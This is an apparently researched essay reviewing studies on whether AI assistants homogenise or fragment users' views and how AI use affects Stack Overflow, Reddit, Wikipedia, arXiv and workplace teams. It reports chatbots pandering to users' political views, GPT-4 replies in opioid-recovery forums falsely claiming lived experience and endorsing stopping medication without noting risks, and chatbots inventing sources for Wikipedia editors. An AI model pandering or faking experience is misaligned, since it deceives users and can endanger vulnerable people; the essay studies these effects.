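Researchers need to measure both how varied each person's recommendations are and how much recommendations differ between people. In a small test described in Salon (2025), ChatGPT received 100 requests to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream, each written as if from a different customer. It suggested one of the two most popular flavours 96 times. This is homogenisation, because almost any two customers would hear much the same advice. If ChatGPT instead remembered each customer and always recommended their usual flavour, each would still hear about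 very few flavours, but different customers would hear about different ones.

Seeing a narrow range for one person is therefore consistent with both predictions. To tell which is correct, researchers have to compare people with each other. Fragmentation means two users' sources, recommendations and beliefs overlap less than they would without the assistant, and homogenisation means they overlap more. To show that personalisation is the cause, researchers also need a comparison group using the same assistant without personal data.

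### Evidence that assistants separate their users

Memory makes an assistant's answers less varied. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 preferences from real conversations with chatbots and paired each with an open question on a related subject. Six models answered every question ten times, with and without a memory system that stored the user's past chats. Two answers counted as the same if the second would tell the user little new. With memory, the models gave 25% fewer distinct answers on average, and the share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% to about 34%.

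Giving the models the user's full chat history did not reduce variety on average, so the loss seems to come from how memory systems select or condense information about the user rather than from personal information itself. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that user profiles and stored memories worsened scores for offering a full range of useful options, by an average of 41.7% across 13 models.

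These figures describe the range one user receives, whereas *AI Pandering* (2026) compares users with different politics. Language models played the users, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to users on different sides and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. This is the pattern one would expect if assistants split people apart, but the study measured only what chatbots say, not what people come to believe.

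Personalisation can make a model more or less deferential to its user, depending on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* tested nine models and found that personalised ones challenged a user's assumptions more when they acted as advisers. When they acted as social peers, they gave up their own position more easily.

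People can also narrow their own searches. In Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, 115 Americans researched a disputed topic, such as student debt relief, using either a web search engine or an AI chatbot. Both tools searched the same balanced set of documents. The researchers scored how far each person's queries favoured their existing view. The average score was 1.5% with web search and 15 to 16% with the chatbot. Participants then read two new articles, one on each side. Chatbot users agreed with the article on their own side more than the opposing one by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for web search users.

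However, participants' attitudes to the topic hardly changed, and chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of web users. The chatbot had no information about its users, so personalisation can't explain the difference. People may ask more leading questions when they talk to a chatbot than when they search the web. In a second experiment, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this habit worse.

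*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) is the closest thing to a trial of personalised opinions. In the study, 1,000 people in Britain spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants trusted the model more, and found it more competent and persuasive, when it shared their opinion, but they changed their minds more when it disagreed.

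This suggests that people could fragment by choice, because users who can choose will tend to prefer an assistant that leaves their views unchanged. But the difference in opinion change may be partly a statistical artefact. People who give a strong answer once often give a milder one when asked again, which here would look like movement towards a disagreeing assistant. The experiment had no group that skipped the discussion or talked to a neutral assistant, so it is unclear how much of the change was real.

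Some trials of personalised assistants haven't measured whether opinions diverge. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, compared chatbots with and without personal information, but measured closeness and trust. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who got personalised replies from a bot moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.10 in the control group. Personalised assistants can evidently bring people closer to the same facts, but the paper attributes the difference to the bot's presence, so it doesn't show what the personalisation added.

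### Evidence that assistants make people alike

Researchers at the University of Southern California reviewed studies of how language models treat different cultures. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, they concluded that the models often reflect a perspective they call WHELM: Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, the models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. Even when users write in other languages, the models often reply with American or European examples, such as US holidays. Developers may then train new models on text people wrote with the old ones, which would reinforce the pattern.

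The review is an opinion article that draws on other people's results, and users may not adopt a model's slant. Rahman and colleagues found a shift towards personal values, which offers some support, but it was short-lived.

Switching to another company's assistant may not add much variety. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* reports that Wenger and Kenett gave creative tasks to many models and found their answers more alike than people's. Models from the same company gave the most similar answers. Raising the models' randomness setting made their answers more varied, but soon turned them into nonsense.

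Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens when people let an assistant choose for them. Using the Facebook profiles of 1,000 Americans, they had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two pages that a user already followed, either with no information about the user or with a summary of her tastes. They compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. Both versions favoured popular pages, the generic version more strongly (0.21 standard deviations, against 0.08 for the personalised one). Both also covered a narrower range of topics, and the personalised version narrowed the range more (0.31 against 0.21).

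In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. AI agents then chose the same number for them. The personalised agent had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' choices differed from people's own.

| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
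| Spread across categories | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| How much the chosen items differed from each other | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Matz told CBS News in June 2026 (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*) that language models homogenise decisions because they predict the most likely answer, which is by definition average. The second study supports this for the generic agent, which chose items that were far more popular than those people chose themselves. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, but from a narrower range for each person.

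This looks like a trade-off between homogenisation and a filter bubble, but Matz and colleagues measured how unusual a choice was by how few people liked it, not by how much users' choices differed from one another. If personalised agents recommended the same obscure film to everyone, they would score well on this measure while making users more alike. Most versions of the personalised agent also failed to give more unusual choices to people with more unusual tastes.

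### Do chatbots moderate political opinion?

In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that convergence could be good for politics. His article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reported a simulation in which every major chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. He called the effect "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to an essay Dan Williams published earlier that month.

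The people in the simulation were language models. According to a critical account by the technologist James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch used survey data to tell half of them what to believe, and had them all discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply.

This formula accounts for much of the result. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and two users start at −0.9 and 0.9. If the chatbot gives both a neutral reply of 0, they end up at −0.72 and 0.72, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth. If it leans towards each user and replies −0.5 and 0.5, they still move closer, to −0.82 and 0.82. If its reply matches a user's opinion exactly, her opinion doesn't change, even though a real person might become more certain. Under this rule, a chatbot can push a user to an extreme only if its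 reply is more extreme than her opinion.

Rosen-Birch objects that nothing justifies the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science*, but that study tested models that researchers had told to persuade people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) notes that the study also found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. That finding counts against the idea that chatbots pull people towards expert views. Rosen-Birch adds that one language model yielding to another is weak evidence about people, and that the column ignores sycophancy.

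*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, also criticises the column, for offering no evidence for its premise that social media is populist. Burn-Murdoch does cite his own earlier analysis, which found that the radical right and left were over-represented among people who post on social media. But that analysis doesn't show how reading those posts affects everyone else.

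The argument can also be made without the simulation. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies build mainly for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, so people who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed get better sources, whatever the developers' motives. The effect depends on what the chatbot replaces, since someone who gives up a partisan feed may well get more moderate information, but someone who gives up a good newspaper may not.

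Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views, and participants' positions became less polarised. Chatbots that listened well also reduced hostility towards people on the other side. But the researchers had instructed these chatbots to disagree. *AI Pandering* suggests that ordinary chatbots often move towards the user's views instead, especially when those views are extreme.

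### Why writers may conform too much

People can become more alike even if they would all prefer more variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Part of the evidence that prompted the model came from an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, who found that AI suggestions pulled people's writing towards Western styles.

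In the model, each writer has a natural style and decides how far to move from it towards the AI's style. Her conformity is 0 if she keeps her own style and 1 if she adopts the AI's completely. Three numbers determine her choice:

- **b**, the benefit of writing in the AI's style, which readers and reviewers find clear and familiar
- **c**, the cost to her of departing from her own style
- **θ**, how much she values sounding different from other writers

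In the simplest case, where each writer's style differs from the AI's in its own unrelated way, she does best for herself by choosing:

conformity = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

But when she moves towards the AI's style, other writers also lose some of their contrast with her. The best level for everybody takes this into account by also subtracting θ_others, the average value that the other writers put on being distinct:

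best conformity = (b − θ − θ_others) / (b − θ − θ_others + c)

If the numerator of either formula is negative, the answer is 0. Suppose the benefit is 1, the cost is 0.4, the writer values her own distinctiveness at 0.2 and the others value theirs at 0.4. She chooses 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67, but the best level for everybody is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. She keeps a third of the difference between her style and the AI's, when it would be better overall if she kept half.

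She doesn't because keeping half would lower her own payoff by about 0.03, even though it would raise the other writers' combined payoff by about 0.06, in units that depend on how far her natural style is from the AI's. This is the same kind of problem as the shared notes. A writer who refuses to use the AI at all is still affected, because the others become less different from her.

Thejaswi and colleagues also model personalised AI, which learns partly from its own user's writing and partly from everyone's. If ρ is the share that comes from the user, the fraction of the original difference between two writers that survives is:

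(1 − conformity) / (1 − ρ × conformity)

With conformity fixed at 0.67, a third of the difference between writers remains when ρ is 0, half when ρ is 0.5 and all of it when ρ is 1. Personalisation can therefore preserve variety in style, which agrees with Matz and colleagues' finding that personalised agents favour less popular choices. But the fraction never exceeds 1, so the model can't represent assistants driving writers further apart than they started.

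In this model, writers have a reason to conform, whereas in the DeepMind population model subcultures collapse through contact with one another. But Thejaswi and colleagues didn't estimate the model's numbers from real writers, so it can't be used to measure how much variety people are losing. Conformity also isn't always harmful in the model. If nobody minds sounding like everyone else, θ is 0 for every writer, both formulas give the same answer, and a common style is useful.

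### How both can happen at once

An assistant can adapt to a user only where it has some sign of what she wants. If she has never mentioned architecture, she will probably get the same answer to a question about it as everybody else, in the same style. But the assistant has plenty to adapt to if she has complained about immigration for months or has just described a quarrel with her sister. We should therefore expect people to become more alike on subjects they don't much care about, and to grow apart on those where they have already taken a side.

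| What to compare between users | Likely direction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | More alike | AI suggestions pulled people's writing towards Western styles |
| Choices left to a generic assistant | More alike | Matz and colleagues found that it picked much more popular items than people did |
| News sources and confidence in facts | Further apart | *AI Pandering* found differences by ideology, using simulated users |
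| Beliefs about who was right in a quarrel | Further apart | People felt more in the right after an approving chatbot than after a disapproving one |

Both effects can occur in the same conversation. In the example with replies of −0.5 and 0.5, the two users' opinions move slightly closer together. But the replies they heard were one point apart, and the users may leave with different newspapers to read and different reasons to think they were right all along. A survey of their opinions alone would show moderation, while questions about where they got their facts, or whether the other side had a point, might show the opposite.

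This combination could make disagreements harder to notice. If two colleagues' assistants polish their messages into the same courteous style, the colleagues may sound as though they agree even though they are relying on different facts.

### Groups that depend on being distinct

A circle of poets who write in a regional dialect, for example, needs poems that differ from the standard language and a shared sense of what good dialect writing is. Homogenisation threatens that difference. If an assistant suggests a standard word for every dialect one, each poem becomes easier to read, and a poet who accepts the suggestions may gain readers. But if most of the poets accept them, little will set the circle apart.

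Thejaswi and colleagues' simplest formulas don't quite fit this case, because they assume that writers' styles differ from the AI's in unrelated ways, while the poets all differ from it in the same way. A poet who keeps writing in dialect will stand out more as the others conform. But readers may take her dialect for a personal quirk instead of a tradition, and younger poets will have fewer people to learn it from.

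Fragmentation would weaken what the poets share. Each poet's assistant might learn her spellings, recommend different writers to her and agree with her when the others criticise a line. Every poem would still be far from the standard language, so a measure of variety across the whole population would show no loss. But the poets might no longer write in the same dialect, or be able to agree on whether a poem in it was any good.

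The kind of personalisation in the model wouldn't solve this, because the assistant learns only from one writer or from the whole population. Learning from one writer preserves each poet's habits, and a small circle of poets has very little influence on what the assistant learns from the population. The assistant doesn't learn what the poets expect of one another in either case.

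## What has happened to online communities whose members use AI?

Large online communities keep dated public records of who asked, who answered and what moderators removed. Researchers can use these records to check whether AI assistants weaken shared norms outside the laboratory. But most of the records only show what happened as AI use spread. To attribute harm to individual alignment in particular, researchers would have to show that a community suffers more when assistants fit each user more closely. The main studies of Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia did not vary how closely assistants fit each user.

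### Members stop asking in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions, answer other people's and vote on the posts. Anyone can find the answers later, so each question helps many people besides the programmer who asked it. If she asks an AI assistant instead, the answer helps only her. As in the shared notes example, each programmer saves time, but the public collection stops growing.

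Stack Overflow now gets almost no new questions, according to monthly counts from the site's public database in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the only cause. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow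 fell by 15% on average over the first six months, with the gap reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and the evidence was weaker.

This is fairly good causal evidence, but only for those six months. The comparison stopped working once people in Russia and China could use good models and the models had improved at mathematics. Stack Overflow later also faced a moderators' strike in 2023 over unclear AI policies and protests in 2024 over a partnership with OpenAI, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

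Personalisation can't explain the early fall. The study's data end in mid-2023, and ChatGPT had no memory of past chats until 2024, so these programmers were leaving for an assistant that had no information about them beyond the current conversation.

### Are sociable forums safer?

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimated that Stack Overflow lost about 12% of its daily visits after ChatGPT's release. The number of questions on its 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier. But Reddit forums on the same topics showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning that people go to Reddit partly for each other's company, which ChatGPT replaces less well than it replaces information.

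Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give a reason to doubt this explanation. They compared 26 Reddit forums that offer practical advice, on subjects such as tax and computer repairs, with 90 hobby forums. Although an assistant can answer many of the questions on the advice forums, posts there rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums in the first six months, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They suggest that Stack Overflow's stricter posting rules may matter, since people who aren't sure their question meets the rules may ask an assistant instead.

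They also repeated their analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, lost 18.3% of their posts after the launch relative to the hobby forums, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years. Comparing a forum with itself a year earlier, as Burtch and colleagues did, can therefore make an existing trend look like an effect of AI. Comparing Stack Overflow with other websites has a different weakness, because the estimate will include the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

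However, long-term decline alone probably doesn't explain the early drop in posts on Stack Overflow. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, then fell by about 20,000 in six months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' estimate also held up when they accounted for each site's own trend.

The effects of AI can be harder to identify on smaller sites. On a site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer grew from about 3 hours to 13. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that the cryptocurrency market slumped at about the same time, and that an earlier slump had cut questions by 64% when ChatGPT was not a factor. The site's experts had also begun to leave before 2022.

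### Which members and questions disappear

Easy questions have declined faster than hard ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. If these shares applied to the whole site, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen from about 16,000 a month to 2,200.

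Easy questions may also give a community more than information, because they help newcomers take part. Newcomers learn what members expect of a good question by asking easy ones, and they can start to contribute by answering them. They lose both chances if an assistant takes over these questions.

Researchers disagree about which members left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions became older on average, which suggests that newcomers left first. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, while posts by people who had posted 1 to 100 times before fell by about a fifth. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that high-reputation members withdrew at an accelerating rate. These studies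 define experience differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

One group's departure from an online community can cause another's. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced members cut back more on answers than on questions, and suggest that answering brings less recognition when fewer people use the site. This would be a chain of departures like the one in Granovetter's threshold model, but nobody has shown that the departures happened in that order.

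These studies count posts and visits. They don't measure whether programmers still expect one another to help strangers, so they don't show directly that this norm has eroded. *Coding Alone?* comes a little closer to showing it, with data from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. It finds that individuals' output has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and comments, but it doesn't measure whether groups work less well as a result.

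Programmers might also endorse the change. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that people get knowledge differently now, but that the knowledge hasn't disappeared. The old answers do remain, but questions about new software that nobody posts don't get answered on the site. In Pang and colleagues' survey of 217 people and interviews with 11, participants increasingly relied on AI for convenience but still turned to communities for complex questions and answers they could trust. They could easily regret losing a community that declined partly because they used it less.

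### AI answers meet a community's norms

AI can also enter a community through the replies members post. Reddit's forums for people recovering from opioid addiction have a norm against directive guidance, such as telling a stranger what dose to take. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI replies would follow this norm and others. They compiled the norms from the forums' written rules, comments that members had voted up or down, and earlier research. GPT-4 replied to 17,341 requests for help posted between 2018 and 2021, and another model, Llama 3, judged whether each reply followed each norm.

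The judge found that 34.99% of the replies broke the norm against directive guidance, for example by recommending a schedule for cutting down a medication. Only 5.14% cited a source, which members expect of factual advice. GPT-4 did much better at respecting anonymity (94.37%) and avoiding self-promotion (98.76%). Mittal and colleagues suggest that models follow written rules more easily because the rules probably appear in their training data. But the forums also have written rules against directive guidance, so writing a norm down doesn't always get models to follow it.

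An AI reply that follows a community's norm could be worse than one that breaks it. Members value advice from people who have been through recovery, and the judge found that 30.02% of the replies shared "lived experience". One began "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself", referring to Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. A reader might trust this advice more because it seems to come from somebody like her.

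These percentages need some caution. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and Mittal and colleagues gave it each forum's name and description but not its rules. They checked the judge against human labels for only 50 replies per norm, and it made some mistakes that would inflate both figures. It sometimes counted a reply as directive when the reply only repeated the dose in the post, and counted "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim of experience. The study has no comparable score for human replies. Some of the unpopular comments the researchers read advised people to quit opioids abruptly, so members clearly break the norms too.

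Nobody posted the GPT-4 replies, so the study can't show harm to the forums. If members often posted such replies, newcomers might conclude that recommending doses is normal, which would weaken the expectations that support the norm against it. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

This case suggests how individual alignment might conflict with a group's norm. Someone in withdrawal may well want a definite instruction, and an assistant that gives her one will break the norm. When one person wrote about wanting to stop taking a medication, GPT-4 called the feeling "completely valid" and didn't mention the risks. The clinical experts on the team thought a good supporter would have gently asked about the reasons. However, GPT-4 knew nothing about these people apart from their posts, so the result is weak evidence about whether a more personal assistant would do better or worse.

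### Output grows faster than review

The preprint server arXiv, where scientists share papers before journals have reviewed them, announced a cap of two papers a month for each submitter in October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

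This fits the prediction that assistants make work faster to produce but no faster to check. The cap makes authors take some account of the moderators' time. But the evidence that AI caused the increase in papers is mainly arXiv's own judgement, with no comparison group, and scientists might have written more papers anyway.

Submissions kept rising in October, the cap's first month, when they reached 42,152, according to a November 2026 Times Higher Education article (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). A limit of two papers affects only people who would have posted more, so the total can still grow if more people post one paper each. It might also have grown faster without the cap.

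The closure of decomp.dev looks similar but probably has a different cause. The site served hobbyists who reconstruct video games' source code from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years, but with AI they can do it far more quickly. In October 2026 the site announced it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026).

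The main problem seems to have been that the hobbyists no longer needed each other. A shortage of reviewers is unlikely to be the main one, because a computer can check the reconstructed code against the original game, as TechSpot notes in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026). If so, decomp.dev is a case where AI help removed members' need for contact with each other. But this is only one site's account of its own closure, and it doesn't show how many members wanted to return to the old way of working.

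### A community that built its own tool

Korean Wikipedia has tried to decide for itself how to use AI. One of its editors told researchers that the site had about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5% as many active contributors. Another editor built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model mainly to translate English articles. The local association, Wikimedia Korea, funded and tested it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the tool's first ten months.

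WikiVault's designers built some of the community's norms into the tool. It writes in the plain style that Korean Wikipedia uses, repairs links and templates, and reminds editors that they must review the result. Each edit has a public tag. Editors also have to switch the tool on in their settings, an obstacle meant to stop people from creating many articles quickly and leaving others to clean up.

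Only 55 editors used WikiVault, about one in 900 of those active in the period. They created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new articles, and added 27.0% of all new text. Almost 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before first using it.

Editors soon fell behind on reviewing translations. Some compared each translation carefully with the original, while another usually published at once and planned to check later. One interviewee reported that 3,366 translations were waiting for review. Editors set up a separate list for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it. In February 2026, after a public discussion, they introduced a daily limit on each person's use. Song and colleagues' data end on the day the limit began, so they can't show whether it worked.

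People who brought over text from English Wikipedia also brought over its editorial choices. One editor said that English Wikipedia accepts calling an athlete "one of the world's best", but that the phrase breaks Korean Wikipedia's norm of neutrality, even with a source. The same editor had noticed more people treating English article styles as correct. If that impression is right, a few dozen people may have begun to change a standard that the whole community had negotiated.

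Korean Wikipedia's editors noticed and pushed back. Some organised an event to write about local subjects, and one travelled to two Korean towns to gather photographs and material. Another observed that the requirements for the highest article grade had shifted towards content that only Korean Wikipedia could offer. Articles with no English counterpart kept appearing at about the same rate, so WikiVault doesn't seem to have displaced local work, though wider use of it might.

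The evidence about the articles themselves is unusually good because the tags let Song and colleagues match 4,360 new WikiVault articles with others created in the same week on similar subjects. The WikiVault articles were about 14 percentage points more likely than the matched articles to lose some text in their first week. Twelve weeks later they were still 65% longer but had about half as many readers. The evidence for changes in the community's standards is much weaker because it comes from interviews with ten WikiVault users, one of whom later joined the research team, and leaves out editors who avoided the tool.

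The community also gave its consent late. The people behind WikiVault released it before any wide debate because one of them expected an abstract discussion of AI to be exhausting and unproductive. The community could govern the tool afterwards because everyone could see where people had used it.

### Wikipedia editors with general chatbots

Wikipedia editors who use ordinary chatbots have to make the text fit the community's norms themselves. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The editors complained of promotional language and invented sources, both of which break Wikipedia's core policies. Before publishing, they had to decide whether the text was suitable, check every claim and rewrite the text in the right tone.

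Experienced editors could tell what to fix in a chatbot's text. One received praise for polishing a section better than its author had ever seen, although ChatGPT had done the polishing. Newcomers often couldn't. One read the chatbot's text several times and didn't know which parts to remove until another editor objected. Others received messages saying that their articles looked machine-made.

Zhou and colleagues call this a "paradox of participation", because chatbots make it easier to start contributing, but using them takes judgement that newcomers haven't yet developed. Newcomers used to learn by fixing small errors and getting feedback. With a chatbot they can begin with a whole article and miss that training. The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they can't show that chatbots made rejection more common, since Wikipedia's newcomers also struggled before chatbots.

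WikiVault eased only part of this problem. One newcomer to Korean Wikipedia said he might have given up if the tool hadn't handled the technical conventions. He had learned about it from a mentor, so he still had contact with an experienced member. An editor who knew the community still had to decide whether a phrase was neutral and what Korean readers needed to know.

### What individual alignment might add

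An assistant that gave everyone identical answers could still draw questions away from Stack Overflow, help authors flood arXiv with papers, and carry English habits into Korean articles, so making assistants less personal would not undo most of the harm in these cases.

Personalisation could further reduce public posting. An assistant with a programmer's whole project in memory can answer questions that she would have to explain at length to strangers, which gives her even less reason to post. But if its memory also records that she enjoys helping others, it might suggest that she publish her solution. Researchers could test the effect of memory by randomly switching it on or off for users of the same assistant and comparing how often the two groups post in public.

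Aligning the assistant with the group instead of the individual would help some of these communities more than others. In the recovery forums, the problem is what the assistant writes, and a model that had learned the forums' norms might write better replies. On Stack Overflow, the private answer may be excellent, but the community loses out because nobody else sees it. Some of Pang and colleagues' interviewees proposed that AI should help people in private and then pass checked answers back to the community. That would address the loss whether the assistant was fitted to one person or to everyone, as long as somebody was willing to check the answers.

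## What happens to teams and organisations when employees use AI?

Employees can't stop working with their colleagues as easily as programmers could leave Stack Overflow. Because employers decide who gets which tools, researchers can give AI to some employees and not others, then compare the two groups. Such experiments give better causal evidence than the records of online communities, although most were designed to measure output rather than norms.

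### Can AI replace a teammate?

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, each spent a day developing ideas for a real problem in their business unit, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair combined one person from research and development with one from the commercial side, as the company's teams usually do. Experts scored the proposals without knowing how each was produced.

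| Who worked on the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

Working with a colleague improved the work of people without AI but made almost no difference for people who had it. The chatbot also provided some of what a colleague from another department would contribute. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI wrote more balanced proposals whatever their background. They also reported more positive emotions.

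These results give a company a reason to stop pairing people up. The estimates are uncertain enough that a second person might still add something, but a manager looking at the table would probably not pay a second salary for that possibility. However, the results cover only one of the two functions of cooperation that Jonker distinguishes. The experts scored what the pairs produced, and a single day is too short to show what colleagues teach each other about how the company expects them to behave.

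In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) studied how people treat an AI partner. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and paired each with another participant or with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose images in the same workspace as the person, and participants didn't learn which kind of partner they had until afterwards.

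People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people paired with another human. But the totals imply that a human pair together produced about 7.7 ads, while a person working with the AI agent produced about 5.8. The teams with AI wrote better text, chose slightly worse images and produced ads that were more alike. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

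Ju and Aral found that people sent 56% more messages to an AI partner than to a human one, and a larger share of those messages dealt with the task. In human pairs, the share of messages that built rapport or expressed emotion was 23% higher. People also left 17% more of the writing to an AI partner. Ju and Aral suggest this is because handing most of the work to a person, unlike handing it to an AI agent, seems unfair and creates a debt.

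Human pairs who exchanged more social messages were also more productive, but teams with AI that exchanged more of them produced fewer and worse ads. These correlations don't show that friendliness helped or hurt, because Ju and Aral didn't assign people a style of conversation.

Someone who spends all day giving orders to an AI partner might start to treat colleagues the same way. The experiment can't test this because each participant had only one partner. A follow-up could give the same people a human partner afterwards and count their social messages. Shirado and colleagues did something similar when they took automatic steering away from some of their drivers.

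### Do employees with AI talk to each other less?

In the one trial that mapped a real company's networks, employees given an AI assistant talked more with their colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) studied 316 employees from 42 teams at a European technology services firm. For three months, a randomly chosen group had an assistant that could draw on the firm's own knowledge, while the rest worked as usual. By the end, employees with the assistant had become more central in the networks of who works with whom and who shares knowledge with whom.

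HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* describes an AI assistant that could look up customer histories, product specifications and past messages. Its users gained an average of 7.8 collaboration connections, compared with 1.1 in the control group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing connections, compared with 0.8. They approached colleagues more often and were also approached more often themselves.

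Büchsenschuss and colleagues propose that the assistant frees up time for collaboration and makes each employee more useful for colleagues to consult. Technical specialists gained more as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had a larger increase in projects handled.

This result is strong evidence against the idea that AI always weakens ties between colleagues. But managers had endorsed the assistant and the firm had trained people to use it, so some of the new connections may come from colleagues discussing a new tool. Most of the new connections also seem to have formed among the assistant's users, since HCL Review describes a denser core in that group and little change in the other group.

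It is also unclear how the researchers assigned the assistant. According to the revised abstract, they randomly assigned individual members of 42 teams, but according to an earlier one, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, they assigned whole teams. If they assigned whole teams, the trial compared only 42 units, and the evidence is weaker than a sample of 316 employees would suggest. If they assigned individuals, people with the assistant worked alongside people without it, and the assistant may have affected both groups.

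The number of connections people have is also a poor measure of what they learn from them. Someone who asks ten colleagues for a customer's order history has more connections than someone who spends an afternoon with a mentor, but may learn less about what colleagues expect of one another.

The assistant's access to the firm's records may explain the result. With those records, an assistant can refer its user to the person who dealt with a customer last year, which it couldn't do with information about the user alone. The trial doesn't show whether this mattered, because nobody in it had an ordinary assistant without the records.

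Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Some said they now went to Claude first with questions they once asked colleagues. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. These are impressions from people who build the product, and the report has no comparison group. Research on open-source programmers supports these impressions to some extent, since those who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked more independently, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

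The two findings are compatible. A newcomer may ask her mentor fewer basic questions and still end up in touch with more people across the firm. She could then miss the conversations that would have taught her the unwritten rules, even though she has more connections.

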